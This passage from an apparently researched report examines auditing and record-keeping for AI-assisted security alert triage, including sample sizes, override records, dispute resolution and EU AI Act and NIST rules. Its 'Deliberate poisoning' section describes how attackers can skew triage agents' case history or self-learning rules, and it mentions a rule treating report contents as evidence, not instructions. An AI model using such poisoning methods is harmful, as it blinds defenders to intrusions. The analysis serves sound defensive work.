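When the ratio is 1, the cutoff should be halfway between the two average scores. If 2% of events are attacks, the ratio is 1 when a miss does 49 times as much harm as a false alarm. If a miss does more harm than that, the detector should also flag events with lower scores. If attacks become rarer and the harm from each error stays the same, it should dismiss more events.

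### Auditing closed items

All these rules rely on estimates that can go out of date once the machine closes alerts without review. Analysts can check the estimates by reinvestigating a random sample of closed alerts, ideally in a blind review.

If a share p of closed alerts is harmful and the auditor recognizes a share r of those, the sample size that gives a 95% chance of finding at least one is

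n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p × r)

or roughly 3 / (p × r) when p is small.

| Harmful share of closed alerts | Sample if the auditor catches all | Sample if the auditor catches 80% | Sample if the auditor catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 37,446 | 59,914 |

At the worked example's rate of one harmful alert in 1,000, an auditor who catches 80% of harmful alerts would have to check 3,744 alerts, which would take 624 hours at ten minutes each. A team that checks only 50 closed alerts a week would have an even chance of finding its first missed attack within about 17 weeks. Chen and colleagues plan to retrain REFINE as soon as a check of its closed alerts turns up a missed threat, but they don't specify how many alerts to check, and that number largely determines how quickly the safeguard works.

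A simple random sample can also miss a problem confined to one detection rule. Suppose one rule accounts for 1% of closures and a fifth of those are wrong. An audit of 299 alerts would include about three from that rule and would have only a 45% chance of finding one of its errors, even if the auditor made no mistakes. Sampling each type of alert separately, as Sophos does, reduces this risk.

Auditors can also concentrate on the dismissals most likely to be wrong. At the error rates in ALERT-BENCH, they would need to check 15 dismissals without any records for a 95% chance of finding an attack, compared with 33 other dismissals. To estimate an overall error rate, the team then has to weight the results by the size of each group. If it checks 50 of 900 other dismissals and finds one attack, then checks 50 of 100 dismissals without records and finds five, the estimated error rate is 2.8%.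 Dividing the six attacks by the 100 checks would give 6%.

Staging attacks measures the machine's miss rate much faster than randomly auditing closed alerts. In the SOC where 1% of alerts are attacks and AIDA misses 3.1% of them, a perfect auditor would need to read about 9,400 closed alerts for a 95% chance of finding a miss. The security team would need only about 95 staged attacks for the same chance, because it would not have to search through harmless alerts. However, staged attacks include only methods the team has thought of, and a random audit can find others.

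Neither check guarantees that a company will discover an intrusion in time. Some attackers now steal data within hours, so a monthly audit will usually find a missed attack after the damage is done. The team can still use the audit to identify which detection rule's alert was wrongly dismissed, and stop automatically closing alerts from that rule before the next attack.

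## How disagreements are recorded, escalated and fed back

When an audit finds a wrongly dismissed alert, the SOC can trace the mistake only if its records show who decided what, when and on what evidence. In Elastic's SOC, the software stores the AI's verdict and confidence for every case, and analysts must choose a closing reason, but the "AI Incorrect?" box and its accompanying explanation are optional.

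### What the required fields can show

With the three required fields, Elastic can count how often the AI and its analysts disagree, in which direction, under which detection rule and at what confidence. The count doesn't depend on analysts ticking the box. The automation team uses it to adjust the agents' instructions or supply missing context.

Even a simple comparison of the AI's answers with the closing reasons requires deciding how the labels match. The AI must answer either true or false positive, but the closing reasons include "benign positive", a common label for an alert that fired correctly on legitimate activity. The agreement rate depends on which of the AI's answers counts as a match for "benign positive".

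Suppose that a rule produces 100 cases in a month and the AI's verdict differs from the analyst's in eight. The required fields show that in six of the eight, the AI answered "true positive" and the analyst closed the case as a false positive. The analysts' explanations might add that three of the six came from a new office whose internet address nobody had added to the asset list, two from analysts who treat blocked attacks as harmless, and one from an analyst who misread a username. The new office needs a database entry, the blocked attacks need a policy decision from the SOC's manager, and the misread username needs a corrected label. Without the explanations, the automation team can't tell the six cases apart. If it responds by making the agent less likely to answer "true positive" under this rule, the agent's new instructions will partly reflect the analyst's mistake.

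The optional fields are also useful when the verdicts match, because Elastic's analysts can note that the AI reached the right verdict but wrote a misleading summary. Without such a note, an error like the invented subdomain that an analyst caught at the university SOC would go unrecorded. A blank field is ambiguous, however, since it can mean either that the AI was right or that the analyst was too busy to fill it in.

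The one-click "AI Correct" button fills in notes automatically. If those notes go into the field for the analyst's summary, the agents will later treat them as an analyst's explanation, even though no analyst wrote them. The button also tags the case, so Elastic could separate these closures from the others and give them less weight.

### One case with a full record

A hypothetical case shows what a fuller record could contain. A detection rule fires when an employee in the accounts department creates an inbox rule. Inbox rules are common in email fraud because they can hide replies from the account's owner.

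| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alert | New inbox rule moves messages containing "invoice" to an archive folder |
| Machine's verdict | 9:02, true positive, low confidence |
| Machine's evidence | Sign-in from an unfamiliar country four minutes before the inbox rule; no earlier sign-ins from that country |
| Analyst saw the machine's verdict | Yes, at 9:20 |
| Analyst's verdict | 9:24, false positive |
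| Analyst's evidence | Trip in the employee's calendar |
| Reason for the override | "Employee is traveling this week" |
| Who settled it | Shift lead, 11:10, kept the analyst's verdict |
| Later outcome | After 12 days, a supplier reported a fake payment request from the account; the lead recorded a true positive |

The times show that the analyst read the machine's verdict first and decided within four minutes. Over many cases, these two fields let the SOC separate independent verdicts from those the machine may have influenced. Here the analyst overruled the machine, so automation bias can't explain the mistake.

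The record must also include the version of the verdict that the analyst read. When a new alert joins an open case, Elastic's agents run again and replace their summary if the verdict or important evidence has changed. They stop rerunning once an analyst takes the case, so the text doesn't change while the analyst is working. But a SOC that wants to know how often its AI changes its verdict must store every version, including those that no analyst read.

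A colleague who reads both the reason and the evidence can spot the mistake, because the trip explains the foreign sign-in but not the inbox rule. The colleague can then turn that into an instruction for the next case. A required text box wouldn't guarantee a useful reason, since the analysts Moosmann and colleagues studied were often right without being able to say why. It is easier to check what an analyst looked at, such as a calendar, than what they were thinking.

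The machine's searches belong in the record for the same reason. Tsegai and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to dismiss an attack when their searches returned nothing. A SOC that logs empty searches can check whether its own agents have this weakness.

A complete log may be too long for an analyst to read. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, argue that a bare verdict leaves no audit trail, while a full chain of reasoning takes too long to produce. They train models to give three to five one-sentence points, selected from chains of about 10 to 15 steps by how strongly each step affects the model's prediction. An analyst who disagrees may need a step that was left out, so a SOC could show analysts the short version and keep the raw search results for disputes.

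The shift lead's entry distinguishes an override that a second person confirmed from one that nobody reviewed again. Only the later outcome shows who was right, and the lead should add it without erasing the earlier verdicts. If the lead replaced "false positive" with "true positive", the dashboard would count the case as agreement between the analyst and the machine.

Microsoft's triage agent records several of these fields when an analyst changes its verdict on an email alert. The feedback page lists the agent's original classification, the change, the analyst's explanation, who made the change and when, and any lesson the agent derived from it. The documentation mentions no field for recording which verdict later proved correct. If a customer removes the agent, the software deletes all the feedback but keeps the history of triaged incidents. A company that switches products could therefore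 lose its analysts' explanations even if it keeps the verdicts.

### Who settles a disagreement

When an analyst and an agent disagree at Elastic's SOC, the analyst's verdict stands. The automation team reads the disagreements afterwards to improve the agents, not to rule on individual cases. This process is fast and suits a team whose analysts are nearly always right, but a wrong override may not be re-examined until an incident exposes it.

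A senior analyst could decide the disputed cases instead. Suppose, as before, that a reviewer is right on 95% of items and a machine on 92%, and that they disagree on 9%. The reviewer is right in two-thirds of these disputes, and both are wrong on another 2% of items. If the reviewer always wins, 5% of the final verdicts are wrong. If a senior analyst settles every dispute and is right in 80% of them, the error rate falls to 3.8%:

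0.20 × 9% + 2% = 3.8%

The senior analyst has to be right in more than two-thirds of disputes to make fewer errors than the reviewer, and disputed cases are probably harder than average. Even a perfect analyst can't reduce errors below 2%, because no dispute arises when the system and the reviewer make the same mistake.

Only someone with the Security Administrator role can reject feedback that Microsoft's agent already uses. If new feedback conflicts with an earlier lesson about a similar email, the agent won't learn from it. An administrator can then reject the old feedback, or the analyst can rewrite the new feedback or save it only for the audit record. The older lesson stays in force unless someone acts, even if the analyst who gave the new feedback knows more.

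Elastic's bug bounty team and Splunk put a case on hold for a person when two AI reviews disagree. The resulting workload depends on volume. Elastic's second review found a problem in about 15% of test cases. Even if every report received such a review and every problem led to a hold, Elastic's program would have only about eight holds a week. A SOC that put 5,000 cases a month through the same process could have up to 750 holds a month. At 30 minutes each, those would take 375 hours, more than two analysts' full-time work.

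An outside body can judge a dispute more impartially, but it may have no power to enforce its decision. The CERT Coordination Center validated the Azure flaw that Microsoft had rejected, but Microsoft still had the final say over its own product. Social media platforms can likewise ignore out-of-court decisions. A company's own SOC usually has no outside body to consult, while an outsourced SOC has its customers. At Sophos, customers report most of the labels that analysts get wrong.

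There is little evidence about how often a second person changes the result. The documentation from Elastic, Microsoft and Splunk doesn't give the share of overrides that are reviewed or reversed. If Nitu published Splunk's counts of changed verdicts and reopened cases, outsiders could see how often earlier decisions are corrected.

### When a past mistake becomes evidence

Before judging a new alert, Elastic's agents look up 30 days of closed cases under the same rule. Suppose one of the 48 false positives in the company's 50-alert example was really an attack that an analyst misjudged. A new alert then arrives with evidence five times as likely in an attack as in harmless activity.

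| | According to the record | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless alerts | 48 | 47 |
| Attacks | 2 | 3 |
| Share of attacks | 4% | 6% |
| Chance that the new alert is an attack | 17% | 24% |

The last row multiplies the number of attacks by five before comparing it with the number of harmless alerts. Based on the record, for example, the new alert's chance of being an attack is 10 / (10 + 48), or 17%. If the SOC escalates any alert with at least a 20% chance, that one mistake makes it dismiss the new alert.

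The mistake does more damage if the attacker uses the same method again. Elastic instructs its agent to cite any earlier case with exactly the same type of activity. The closest match would be the misjudged case, so the agent could report that an analyst had already examined this behavior and found it harmless. That is a much more persuasive reason to dismiss the alert than a 96% false-positive rate.

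The analyst who reviews the new alert may accept the argument. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts missed 46% of malicious emails when they saw a wrong dismissal, compared with 17% in the control group. If those rates applied here and each decision were independent, the chance of missing all of three more attacks of the same kind would be about 10% with the wrong dismissal shown and 0.5% without it. In practice the decisions wouldn't be independent, because every wrong closure strengthens the case for the next one. Each wrong closure would also be counted as agreement on the dashboard.

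A single mistaken closure drops out of the lookup after 30 days. But if analysts repeat the mistake within that time, the new closure replaces the old one, and the agents can keep citing the error as long as the attacks continue.

The loop is more dangerous if the history includes cases the machine closed itself. Elastic now lets AI close 12% of cases without an analyst. An earlier design it described searches for recent cases involving the same users or addresses and flags those already marked as false positives for the same alert. If such a search included cases closed by software, one AI verdict could support the next without anyone checking either. An agent that wrongly dismissed three attacks among 50 alerts would then find all 50 recorded as false positives. To prevent this, a SOC can label each closure as the work of an analyst, a one-click confirmation or software, and use only the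 first kind as evidence.

Correcting a misjudged case also means reopening the later cases that relied on it. In the invented email case, agents could have cited the false closure during the 12 days before the supplier's report. Elastic requires its agent to include the number of any matching case and a link to it. A SOC with this kind of citation can search for every later case that relied on the misjudged one.

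### Deliberate poisoning

An attacker can exploit the feedback loop without access to the case database. Suppose the attacker triggers the rule in the example 150 times through harmless activity, and analysts correctly label all 150 alerts as harmless and close them. The record now shows two attacks in 200 alerts, so the same evidence implies a less than 5% chance of an attack, down from 17%.

When a triage system considers only a short history, an attacker can more easily make a rule's alerts look harmless by repeatedly triggering it with harmless activity. Elastic's agent reports the percentage of harmless alerts among the last 50 cases under a rule, so if the rule had caught two known attacks, 50 later harmless triggers could push both out of that figure. The attacker risks being noticed, because a sudden burst of alerts may attract attention, and Elastic's agent also looks for users,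 addresses and computers that recur across cases.

*Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack with the opposite effect, aimed at a security defense that writes its own rules after observing harmful behavior. The attacker lets the defense learn from a real attack, and the defense stores a rule that blocks that attack but also causes a lasting loss of availability, presumably by blocking legitimate work.

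Bug bounty programs are exposed to poisoning because anyone can submit a report. Elastic's list of threats includes reports written to gradually change what its AI classifies as valid. The AI can't currently learn from the outcome of a report, because its instructions are part of a fixed machine image and every run starts from the same state. The company plans to feed human decisions back into the calibration data, which could correct the AI's mistakes but would also give attackers a way to influence it over time that the current design prevents. Chen and colleagues assume that nobody tampers with the alerts or labels from which REFINE learns, so their results don't show how poisoning would affect it.

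### Reviewed changes and fresh samples

Splunk requires human review before past cases can influence future verdicts. Nitu's system does not train itself after each ticket. Lessons are added to its rules only after a review of test runs and outcomes. The system treats everything in a report or its attachments as evidence to check, never as an instruction.

Analysts who want Microsoft's agent to learn from an override can first preview the lesson it has drawn from their explanation. Microsoft recommends specific feedback, such as naming the one domain that is allowed to send file-sharing links. It warns that a broad statement like "mass internal emails with attachments are phishing" can lead the agent to classify too many emails as malicious.

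People can only review rules they have time to read. Chen and colleagues report that REFINE's final instructions stayed between about 4,100 and 7,600 tokens (word fragments), or several pages of text, while those from the rival method ACE ran from 18,000 to 58,000 tokens. A senior analyst could check REFINE's instructions after each update but could easily miss an error in ACE's.

REFINE uses a model to revise its rules, and its instructions to that model can turn a reviewer's mistake into a rule. When two similar alerts have different human verdicts, the model must look for a detail that explains the difference and add it to the rules as a condition. This works well if the analysts had a good reason to treat the alerts differently, such as a firewall that had blocked one of the two addresses. If one analyst made a mistake, the model may add a condition based on an irrelevant detail, such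 as the employee's department. Recording whether anyone had confirmed each verdict would let the system exclude doubtful pairs.

Chen and colleagues also discard old examples. When a check finds a missed threat or accuracy falls significantly, for example to more than two standard deviations below its recent average, REFINE draws a new sample from the latest period and relearns its instructions. This removes both old mistakes and old standards. But the new sample helps only if its labels come from people, and after deployment the latest records also include alerts that the system closed. A SOC would have to exclude those alerts or have an analyst judge a sample of them.

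Relying on fresh samples can also discard useful knowledge. If an attack occurs twice a year, a sample from the past month will probably contain no example of it. Chen and colleagues avoid keeping old borderline cases because these would tie the system to outdated standards. A SOC could let judgment calls expire but keep confirmed intrusions, since those attacks took place regardless of how much risk the company now accepts.

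### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules on logging and human oversight only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 12 of the text adopted in 2024 requires these systems to log events automatically so that people can trace how they operated. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. It also calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organizations using these systems to assign oversight to competent people and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

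These articles do not require a record of every override and its reason. Article 12 requires records to identify the human reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. For that use, Article 14 generally requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. Mills (*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026) reports that an amending regulation postponed the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and left the human oversight duties unchanged. According to European Parliament Research (*AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026), the law will take full effect in 2028. Raposo (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026) calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they mainly bought time.

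The deadline will probably make little difference to the systems discussed here. The Act's Annex III lists eight high-risk areas, including critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement, but does not name alert triage, bug bounties or content moderation. The critical infrastructure category covers safety components, and the Act's introductory text says that components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components, so alert triage in a power company's SOC would probably not qualify.

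It is less clear whether triage systems fall outside the employment category, which includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behavior. Elastic's agents check whether an employee is new or about to leave, but they do so to interpret an alert. A company that used the same data to rank its staff as possible insider threats could have a high-risk system. As *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) explains, an organization that repurposes another company's AI for a high-risk use takes on a provider's duties.

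### What NIST recommends

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revised its incident response guidance, SP 800-61, in April 2025. Zhao and colleagues cite it as a source for the rule that triage systems "must maintain auditability", but its recommendations are voluntary for private companies. The guidance is organized around NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a list of outcomes that a security program should achieve. For example, investigators should record their actions and preserve the integrity and origin of those records, and the organization should escalate incidents when necessary.

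The guidance leaves each organization to decide how to record a machine's verdict, a reviewer's override and the order in which they occurred. The framework's outcome on investigation records is in its part on incidents, and an alert that a machine dismisses never becomes an incident. A SOC could therefore document its incidents carefully and still keep very few records of its automatic dismissals.
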